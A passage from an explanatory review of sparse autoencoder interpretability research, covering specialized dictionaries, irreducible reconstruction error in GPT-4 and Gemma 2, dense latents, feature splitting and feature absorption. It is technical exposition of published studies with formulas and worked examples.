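A feature that appears on average once in a billion tokens has about an 85% chance of never appearing in a set of 160 million. Koriagin and colleagues make the general point too, but they judge when a dictionary has enough data mainly by the share of variance it reconstructs. That share could level off while most of the rarest features are still missing.

### Dictionaries for one subject

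Training a dictionary for one subject, as the Anthropic team did for biological weapons, takes less compute than trying to build a complete one. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed a general method for this, called specialized sparse autoencoders. They start with an ordinary dictionary and a small sample of text on the subject. They search a large body of text for similar passages, then continue training the dictionary on what they find.

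For physics, the sample had only 9,200 tokens, and the search expanded it to 13.9 million. The researchers compared three ways to choose passages. One matched keywords. Another turned each passage into a vector that represents its meaning and took those closest to the sample. The third, TracIn, estimated how much training on a passage would help with the sample, using gradients of the dictionary's loss L:

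TracIn(z, z′) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

Here z is the candidate passage and z′ is the sample. A high score means a training step on the passage would also lower the loss on the sample. Choosing passages by meaning worked better than matching keywords, especially when the test text had a different format from the sample. Reranking the results with TracIn helped slightly more. All of these methods beat further training on general text.

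The specialized dictionary also covered more of the rare words in physics papers. For each latent, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens it promotes most, then checked how many words in the papers appeared on at least one list. This is indirect evidence, since a latent can promote a rare word without representing the concept behind it.

Even within one subject, ordinary training favors common concepts because it minimizes the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the dictionary reconstructs worst:

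L̃(t) = (1/t) × log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(t × Lᵢ)]

Lᵢ is the loss on example i, N is the number of examples, and t sets the tilt. As t approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. If nine examples have a loss of 1 and a rare tenth has a loss of 5, the average is 1.4, but the tilted loss is 2.85 with t = 1 and 4.77 with t = 10. Training therefore lowers the tilted loss most by improving the rare example.

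In a small test model, the method lowered the worst errors and slightly raised the average error. In the physics dictionaries, it increased coverage of rare words, and explanations of the latents better predicted when they would fire. The latents were also broader, so the method may be better for detecting a rare subject than for controlling one specific concept.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether a specialized dictionary, trained without the tilt, helps remove an unwanted feature. They used a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. When they ablated the latents that carried gender information, accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with a general dictionary and to 88.5% with a specialized one.

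Retraining the classifier after the ablation removed most of that advantage, bringing the two dictionaries to 89.0% and 89.5%. The experiment shows that a dictionary can benefit from training on text similar to the task, but because gender is a very common concept, it provides little evidence about rare features.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested a broader subject, medicine, by training dictionaries for Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than general ones of the same size, and they included latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the field should train dictionaries for particular subjects instead of ever larger general ones. But part of the gain in explained variance may come from the format of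 the data, because about 94% of the examples are multiple-choice questions from a single collection.

Training a general dictionary on a new subject can also damage what it has already learned. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* by leaving the original dictionary unchanged and training a second one on its reconstruction errors. They then add the outputs of the two dictionaries. The second has only 1,024 latents, about five of which are active on each token.

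On Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, adding a small dictionary for one subject raised the share of variance explained from 57% to 72% on chemistry text and from 46% to 73% on Russian text. On United Nations debates, the share rose from 69% to 77%, while the change on general text was under 1%. Retraining the whole dictionary on the debates instead raised the share there to 85%, but lowered it on general text from 72% to 52%. Several small dictionaries can be used at the same time, so a safety team could add one for each subject it is concerned about.

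All of these methods need someone to choose the subject first. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that poor sample text can make a dictionary miss relevant concepts. This problem is manageable for biological weapons, because experts can write or collect suitable text, but it is much harder for a behavior nobody has anticipated, because nobody knows what text to collect.

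## Gemma 2 and GPT-4: what the reconstruction error contains

A larger dictionary, or one trained on the right subject, can recover features of the model that the current dictionary hasn't learned. If the reconstruction error contains only such features, it should keep shrinking as dictionaries grow, and explaining the rest of the model would mostly require larger dictionaries. But the error may also contain something that a larger dictionary of the same kind would never capture. The post *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists several possibilities. Researchers may be bad at training dictionaries, or may allow too few latents to be active at once. Part of the signal may be dense, meaning present on most tokens. Or the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders may be wrong.

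### A power law plus a constant

An early sign that the error contains more than missing features came from OpenAI. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in 2024, trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small and on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. They measured the error as a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

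Here x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation x, and x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always guessing the average. Variance explained is 1 minus FVU.

For GPT-4, the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of training compute followed this curve:

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

C is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The first term is constant. The second is a power law that falls slowly, and halving it takes about 3,800 times as much compute. For a dictionary trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, the curve predicts an FVU of about 0.15, with the constant term making up 60% of it.

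Gao and colleagues were not sure there should be a constant, but their curves fit much better with one. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise. A dictionary can't compress noise into a few reusable directions, so extra latents barely help. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found that error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04 on random Gaussian data, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2's activations. Halving the error would take 14 times as many latents on GPT-2 and 33 million times as many on the noise. Over any range of dictionary sizes that is practical to train, the error from noise would look like a constant.

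The constant is not a strict limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary, with a separate latent for every possible direction, could copy every activation perfectly with one active latent. Such a dictionary would be useless as an explanation. The constant also depends on the fit. A second formula for GPT-4, which accounts for the number of active latents, gives about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128, roughly twice the 0.09 from the first formula. So there is good evidence that part of the error is hard to remove, but the size of that part is uncertain.

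### What the missing part costs GPT-4

Variance explained describes the copy, while people usually care about what the model does with it. The standard measure is the loss recovered when the copy replaces the original activation, as in the one-layer test by Bricken and colleagues:

loss recovered = (loss with layer zeroed − loss with copy) / (loss with layer zeroed − original loss)

The 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2%, but almost any sensible copy of the activations gets a high score. The score's denominator is the increase in loss from zeroing the activations at a whole layer, which is huge because zeroing them wrecks the model. If GPT-4's loss were 2.0 and rose to 13 when the layer was zeroed, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.2 with the copy, which would make the right token about 18% less likely on average.

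Gao and colleagues preferred to express the damage in terms of compute. A language model's loss falls predictably as developers use more compute to train it, so any loss can be matched to the amount of compute that would normally produce it. With the dictionary inserted, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. In the example, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of 2.2.

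The same dictionary therefore recovers 98.2% of the loss but loses the benefit of 90% of the compute. The second figure is much more useful for explaining what makes a leading model better than its predecessors, because those improvements are most at risk of being lost. It is still an average and doesn't show which abilities suffered. The experiments also used passages of only 64 tokens, so they hardly tested abilities that depend on a long document.

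Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added. A dictionary size that works well on one model may therefore be too small for a larger successor.

### Variance is a poor guide to effect

Some directions in a model's activations vary a lot but have little effect on its output. Shi and colleagues describe a direction that had the highest variance at one site in GPT-2 but no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents to represent it, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two.

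A small part of a vector's variance can also affect a model's answers more than the rest does. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 report in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied concept vectors. To compute each vector, the researchers took the model's activation for "Tell me about" followed by a concept and subtracted the average activation for a hundred other concepts. They then split the vector into a part built from the directions that most affect which words the model will produce, and a remainder. The first part contained only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching part of another concept's vector, that other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

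The directions were chosen for their effect on the output, which made the small part of the vector along them more likely to have a large effect. Even so, a dictionary could reproduce more than 90% of such a vector's variance and still lose most of its effect on the answer. Nobody has shown that real dictionaries miss this part in particular.

Outside language, *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 dictionaries by how well their directions steer the model. The dictionary that steered best had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.067, which was worse than average, while the lowest FVU was 0.023. Only 10.5% of the best-steering dictionary's latents were alive.

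### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error itself in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded about 247,000 activations from general text. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

Their curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, has the same shape as the one for GPT-4. Shi and colleagues give it as

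FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^−0.317

where n is the number of latents. The table shows what this implies.

| Latents | FVU on the fitted curve | Share of the error due to the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 60% |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 74% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 85% |

Increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to a million removes less than a third of the reconstruction error, and most of the remaining error doesn't shrink as latents are added.

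The part of the error that shrinks as latents are added also hints at the size of the tail of features. In the simplest version of Michaud and colleagues' model, this error falls as 1/n^α, which would put α at about 0.32 and leave roughly a fifth of the total variance outside the top hundred features. If some latents go to tiling a few common features, α could be higher and the tail thinner. In either case, variance may not match importance.

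Engels and colleagues then asked how much of the error they could predict. Their first prediction concerned only its size. They looked for one fixed vector a that makes a · x as close as possible to the squared length of the error:

a · x ≈ ‖x − x̂‖²

This weighted sum explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in error size across all the dictionaries. Outside the first few layers, it predicted error size much better than the current token or the model's loss did.

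Missing features would explain this result. Suppose the dictionary lacks two features at right angles, one with strength 3 when present and the other with strength 4. If a is the sum of both features at those strengths, a · x is 9 when only the first is present, 16 when only the second is, and 25 when both are. In each case, a · x equals the squared length of the error. The match is only approximate if features vary in strength or overlap.

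The second prediction was of the error vector itself, using a table of weights B, again the same for every token:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, averaged over the dimensions of the activation. To see why a linear map can predict any of the error, suppose activations have three coordinates and the dictionary copies only the first two. The error is then the third coordinate, which the map can extract from the activation. A high score therefore suggests that the dictionary misses whole regions of the space. The copies were also about 10% shorter than the originals, but this doesn't fully explain the map's predictions. If it did, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, and it didn't.

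The linear share fell as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if they were learning the missing features. To see what remained, Engels and colleagues calculated the variance left unexplained by the copy and the linear prediction together:

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

R² is the share of x's variance that the sum in brackets explains. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew if the number of active latents stayed the same, and fell when more latents were active. In some other layers it also fell somewhat with dictionary size, though there were fewer dictionaries to compare.

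In the 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error were about equal, so each was around 15% of the variance of the activations. The constant in the fitted curve is 18.6%, slightly more than the nonlinear part. If both trends continue, a very large dictionary would still leave all of the nonlinear error and a little of the linear error.

### The same tokens stay difficult

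Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger dictionary's error on each token well by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error on that token by the same constant for all tokens. The predictions got worse as the difference in size grew but stayed good throughout. On a sample of a hundred tokens, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error hardly changed.

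If the error consisted only of missing features, a larger dictionary should remove almost all the error on tokens whose missing feature it had just learned and leave other tokens unchanged. A steady error on the same tokens across dictionary sizes suggests that something else contributes. It also means that a small dictionary can help researchers find the passages where a larger one will be unreliable.

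### Three tests of the two parts

Any vector can be split into a predictable and an unpredictable part, so the split may not be meaningful. Engels and colleagues ran three tests to see whether the parts differ.

They first tried to predict the size of each part from the activation, as they had for the whole error. Across 329 dictionaries, this worked less well for the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part therefore looks less like a sum of missing features, by the reasoning about right angles above.

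The second test was to train a new dictionary on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability, measured by whether a language model could use a description of a latent to predict when it fires. Both differences are modest, and a new dictionary could still find some structure in the nonlinear part.

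The third test measured how much of the lost performance came back when the copy plus one part of the error was inserted into Gemma 2 9B. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more than its share. Leaving out the nonlinear part therefore hurts predictions about as much, for its size, as leaving out the linear part.

It would be a mistake, though, to read this as proof that the nonlinear part contains features that the model uses. An error can arise because the dictionary omits something or because it adds something wrong. Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

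x − x̂ = missing features + dense component + introduced error

The introduced error comes from mistakes on features that the dictionary does have, such as getting a latent's strength wrong. Suppose a dictionary regularly makes one latent too strong when another is active. Replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction would raise the loss, and adding the error back would undo the increase, but the error would not correspond to anything in the model that researchers had failed to explain. Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear part of the error is mostly introduced error, and the linear part is mostly missing features and the dense component.

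They tested this on artificial data by treating a dictionary's reconstructions as real activations and running them through the dictionary again, with some latents hidden to imitate missing features. They added noise before this second pass to imitate a dense component and after it to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the dense component and the introduced error correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But when they built the data from random directions instead, the method went wrong even without noise. It seems to depend on some structure in real latents that random directions lack, and nobody knows whether the features still missing from dictionaries share that structure.

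The third test averages the loss over ordinary text at one layer, so it doesn't measure the importance of any particular behavior either. Damage to a rarely used ability would barely change the average.

Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. A slower, more careful search for which latents to use on each token cut the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error. Dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs and for the preceding layer did somewhat better, each predicting 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. Using them could slightly shrink the error nodes in a circuit.

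### Do dictionary errors do unusual damage?

Researchers also dispute how much harm these errors cause for their size. In 2024, Gurnee found that inserting a dictionary's copy into GPT-2 small changed the model's predictions much more than inserting a random vector at the same distance from the original. Gurnee called such errors pathological. The result was worrying because it suggested that dictionaries systematically miss or distort what matters most.

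But a random vector may affect the model too little to be a fair comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random direction is spread evenly over all of them. If a model with 768 dimensions responded to changes in only 77, a random step would have about a tenth of its squared length in those 77, while a step made of real features could have all of it there.

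Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found support for this in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*. In one experiment, GPT-2's predictions barely changed until steps in a random direction had turned an activation by about 40 degrees. Steps towards the activation from another text had an effect sooner. This suggests that an error made up of real features would do more damage than a random error of the same size, without being pathological.

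*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in this comparison. The step from activation x to another activation y is y − x, which partly erases x, and erasing what the model was representing is bound to have a large effect. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in its result. For a fairer comparison, Lee and Heimersheim moved x in the direction y − z, where y and z are two other activations. This direction still combines real features but doesn't subtract x.

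On about two million tokens, the dictionary errors were no longer unusually harmful by this standard. At layer 6, their effect nearly matched that of the new comparison. The match varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim leave the reason open. Engels and colleagues say the unusual harm disappeared, a slightly stronger claim than the original results support.

The correction resolves the puzzle, but dictionary errors still change predictions far more than random errors of the same size, apparently because they lie in directions that the model uses. Anyone who treats a 20% error as 20% random noise will therefore underestimate its effect.

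*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also suggests that a list of active latents leaves something out, because how the latents combine seems to matter too. The study built artificial activations from latents, matching several of their statistical and geometric properties. These behaved more like real activations than cruder imitations did, but they lacked the plateaus seen in real activations, where a small change has little effect.

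### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

One candidate for the dense component is information that the model needs on almost every token, such as its position in a sentence. A sparse dictionary is badly suited to this information because only a few latents can be active on each token, and a latent that is always on counts toward that limit every time. Dictionaries still learn some latents that fire on 10 to 50% of tokens, and researchers long suspected that these were training artifacts.

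Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions used by the dense latents from the activations. A new dictionary trained on the result learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions used by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Dense latents therefore come from something in the model's activations, not from the training procedure.

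Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Counting latents therefore overstates the number of features. Sun and colleagues sorted some of the dense latents by function. Several in the early layers track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. At layer 25, about a fifth of them promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter.

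Another group lies in directions that barely influence the next token directly. Their tokens and activations look meaningless, so a person reading examples would probably dismiss them. But ablating one pair made the model noticeably more confident in its predictions. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations, which suggests the model uses these directions to adjust its confidence through that step.

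Another group of latents seems to have no fixed meaning. One pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of such a pair and used a language model to judge which topic the continuation resembled. For the best pairs, the model judged the answer unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when it had examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. A short description such as "mentions healthcare" would not cover latents like these, though a description of their role might.

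Over half of the dense latents remain unexplained. A latent that fires on a third of all tokens may rank near the top in average importance even if its effect each time is small. Ablating some of the dense latents had little effect on confidence, and nobody has ranked them all by importance. But an explanation may miss some of a model's most common features as well as its rarest.

Allowing many more latents to be active lowers the error but doesn't solve the problem. The 2024 version of the OpenAI paper describes how, in GPT-2 small, many latents became dense and noticeably harder to interpret once 256 to 512 were active on each token, and the usual scaling laws began to break down.

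### Features with several dimensions

The error may also contain parts of features with several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which form a circle in some models. If each latent covers one arc of the circle, four evenly spaced latents leave about 18% of the variance unexplained, eight leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%. With enough latents, a circle therefore leaves almost no error, and Shi and colleagues likewise caution that curvature alone doesn't explain the constant.

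Features with many dimensions are harder to reconstruct. If a feature varies in D independent ways and only one latent can be active for it, the error falls roughly as 1/n^(2/D), where n is the number of latents. With D = 10, halving the error takes 32 times as many latents. With D = 50, it takes 33 million times as many, the same as for the Gaussian noise. Such a feature could be orderly and important to the model and still appear as a constant in the scaling curve.

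A dictionary can reconstruct a curved feature better by using several latents at once, and dictionaries seem to do this in practice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined curved features in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. A compact dictionary would need about as many latents as the feature has dimensions, but the variance explained kept rising well past that number of latents. To represent years, most of the dictionaries used some latents for the decade and others for the last digit. Much of a curved feature can therefore be in the reconstruction rather than the error, spread over many partly redundant latents.

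The error also depends on the text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) works out which features an ideally trained dictionary could leave in its error. A feature can stay there if it varies widely while each of the latents is off. But if "Labrador" appears only when "dog" does, a dictionary with a latent for "dog" has to mix the Labrador direction into that latent, so "Labrador" has no latent of its own and isn't a separate part of the error either. Dictionaries of several sizes trained on web text violated the paper's conditions when they were applied to code, where their errors contained patterns that an ideal dictionary for code would not have left.

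## Feature splitting and absorption: when the dictionary changes the count

A larger dictionary lowers the reconstruction error, but it also splits single latents from smaller dictionaries into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Using three dictionaries for the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. So a statement like "the top 100 features cover 90% of the behavior" depends on the dictionary as well as on the model.

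### How splitting lengthens the tail

Suppose five latents of a small dictionary matter for a set of questions about American cities. The San Francisco latent carries 40% of the total importance, and the others carry 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, so the top two cover 70%.

A larger dictionary replaces the San Francisco latent with eleven latents. Each fires on a different eleventh of the original's tokens and has the same effect there, so each carries 3.6% of the importance. The top two latents in the dictionary now cover only 45%, and it takes seven to reach 70%. Together, the San Francisco latents are as important as the original, but none ranks higher than fifth.

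Splitting doesn't lengthen the list for any single question, because only one San Francisco latent fires, as before. It mainly lengthens lists that average over many prompts. Splitting could explain part of the turnover between prompts that Li and Subramani found for latents, but not the even greater turnover they found for neurons, which a dictionary doesn't split.

If every latent splits into eleven equal parts, each fills eleven places in the ranking instead of one. Under the power law with α = 0.5, the share of the total covered by the top 100 latents then falls from 92% to 75%. The curve stays equally steep, but it becomes flatter if common latents split into more parts than rare ones do. Michaud and colleagues found that firing frequency fell with an exponent of 0.74 in a Gemma 2 dictionary with 16,000 latents and 0.57 in one with 32,000. Uneven splitting would produce this change,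 although the two dictionaries may also differ in other ways.

### New latents and finer versions of old ones

Larger dictionaries also learn concepts that smaller ones lack. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAE stitching, a method for separating these new concepts from finer versions of latents the smaller dictionaries already had. The paper applies it to eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and to two for Gemma 2 2B.

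The basic test adds one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and the researchers call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the latent's information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They compared each direction d in the larger dictionary with every direction d′ⱼ in the smaller one and kept the highest value:

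s = maxⱼ (d · d′ⱼ) / (‖d‖ ‖d′ⱼ‖)

They counted a GPT-2 latent as novel if s was below 0.7, and a Gemma latent if s was below 0.4. They chose both thresholds after exploring the data, so the exact counts are somewhat arbitrary.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 879 resembled latents in the smallest dictionary, which had 768, and the other 657 were novel. Most of the added capacity at this size therefore went to new information. One novel latent responds to "make sure". The smallest dictionary's error was 22% higher where this latent fires than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was only 13% higher. Nobody has measured how much of the added capacity goes to new information in dictionaries as large as those for Claude.

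Leask and colleagues also turned a small dictionary into a larger one gradually, first adding the novel latents and then exchanging groups of old latents for the matching groups of reconstruction latents. Both steps improved the reconstruction of the model's activations on average. Adding latents increased the number active per token, while exchanging groups usually reduced it.

In some of those groups, a single latent in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, so these aren't cases of one latent splitting into parts. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one fires. The sparsity penalty favors the nine, although they carry no new information. With twenty colors and twenty shapes, the first approach takes 40 latents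 and the second takes 400.

### Breaking latents into parts

If large dictionaries contain many such combinations, researchers should be able to split them into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the model's activations. It had 2,304 units, or meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

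Latents often break down into parts that make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E, and one for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of small ordinary dictionaries.

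This suggests a much shorter list, with one meta-latent for every 21 latents. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Apart from the capital E, the parts of the Einstein latent would describe Max Planck about as well. The evidence concerns directions and descriptions, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses the parts separately.

Leask and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to produce a unique and complete list of indivisible units. They recommend trying several sizes for each task.

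### Absorption: latents with exceptions

Splitting does little harm if people can find all the pieces. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome form, feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the model's activations, and found the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's. No dictionary's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. Dictionaries with few active latents per token tended to learn letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Those with many active latents tended to learn letter latents that caught more of the words but also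 fired on more of the wrong ones.

One latent at layer 3 appeared to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", which had a separate latent. The "short" latent's direction contained about a fifth as much of the S direction as the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the S component from the latent's direction. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the general latent's function for this word.

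A short calculation shows why training favors this. Let f₁ be the feature "starts with S" and f₂ the feature "short", two directions of length 1 at right angles. The number δ measures absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The general latent has encoder weights f₁ − δf₂ and direction f₁. The specific latent has encoder weights f₂ and direction f₂ + δf₁. On the word "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂, the general latent fires with strength 1 − δ, and the specific one fires with strength 1. The copy is

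(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The copy is perfect whatever δ is, but the total activity is 2 − δ. The sparsity penalty therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the general latent is silent on "short". (The penalty given earlier for Claude's dictionaries also counts the length of each direction. With that included, the cost on "short" still falls, from 2 to about 1.41.)

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial example with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, absorption appeared. Absorption was partial when the rarer feature occurred without the more common one 5% of the time. The more common feature's latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs that contained both. So absorption can make a latent's strength unreliable even when it fires.

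To measure how often absorption occurs, the researchers took the words that a probe classified correctly. They counted a word as a case of absorption if all the main latents for that letter were inactive and one other latent, which pointed partly in the probe's direction, clearly had the largest effect on the answer. Every dictionary they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity.

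*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average absorption rate of 19% for Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with 65,536 latents that use Batch TopK, a common design that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires weakly.

Absorption distorts importance rankings as well as explanations. The general "starts with S" latent loses weight to many word-specific ones, so it looks weaker in the ranking and the tail is longer. Someone who reads examples where the general latent fires will find that nearly all start with S, but won't see the S words on which it fails to fire. A latent that a safety team monitors for deception could have the same kind of gap, most likely for types of deception common enough to have their own latents.

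### How often latents miss similar text

Absorption is one reason a latent can miss cases that its description seems to cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such misses regardless of cause. For each latent, they collected 15 snippets of text that activated it and had a language model write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets on which it fired. The language model was given only the original snippets, so a poor description of the latent couldn't lower the score.

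For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries with a million. The larger dictionaries therefore missed about twice as many of the new snippets. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fired. Smaller tests on seven dictionary designs and two models showed the same trend.

Some latents with a clear meaning still had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in one of the million-latent dictionaries, 82 fired on at most half of the new snippets, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor snippets probably don't explain the misses. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the missed snippets indistinguishable from text that activates the latent, and gave 83% of genuine examples the same rating.

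These averages cover only latents that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and kept firing when the researchers shortened the surrounding text. These conditions excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries. The results therefore describe common latents that need little context, and it is unknown how reliably the rest fire.

### Where extra latents go

Every latent that a dictionary spends on a common feature is one fewer for rare features. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a budget problem. Feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of tokens, receives nᵢ latents, and leaves a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it occurs. Training a dictionary with N latents then amounts to this:

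minimize Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

In the simple version described earlier, each feature needs only one latent. But features with several dimensions may keep taking up more latents, and for these Michaud and colleagues assume that L(n) is proportional to n^−β. When β is small, each extra latent helps only a little, but the gains continue over many latents.

Suppose all features behave this way and their frequencies follow the power law pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α). At the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent would help. The gain from one more latent on feature i is about β pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β). Making this equal for all features gives

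nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

The dictionary reaches its limit at the feature that would receive just one latent. If this is the D-th most common feature, then nᵢ = (D/i)^γ, and the total is

N = D^γ × (1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + … + 1/D^γ)

If α is smaller than β, γ is below 1, and the sum in brackets keeps growing as D does. For large D, the equation becomes D ≈ (1 − γ)N, so the dictionary finds a number of features proportional to its size. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the sum approaches a constant, Z. The number of features found is then about (N/Z)^(1/γ), which grows more slowly than N. These are the results for α = 0.5:

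| β | Features found by 1 million latents | Features found by 100 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 260,000 | about 25 million |
| 0.1 | about 11,000 | about 300,000 |

In the bottom right case, the most common feature alone takes up about 30 million latents.

The earlier simulation, in which 100 million latents captured only 3 million features, used a milder assumption. Only the most common feature could keep taking up more latents, and every other feature needed exactly one. By the same balancing rule, a β of about 0.1 is enough to produce the simulation's result.

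A dictionary's scaling curve doesn't show which regime it is in, because the loss falls as a power law in both, as N^−α in the first and N^−β in the second. Michaud and colleagues don't settle which regime real dictionaries are in, but they give reasons to doubt that those dictionaries waste latents on this scale. One is that extra latents soon stop helping when features also vary in strength. Their artificial features absorbed thousands of latents only when every point lay at the same distance from the center.

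They also checked whether many latents point in almost the same direction, as they should if thousands of latents covered one feature with few dimensions. In public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a neighbor that close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, but in the one that the researchers examined, the neighbor never fired in over 250 million tokens. Close neighbors were more common in a dictionary for Inception-v1, an image model, although these may be duplicates.

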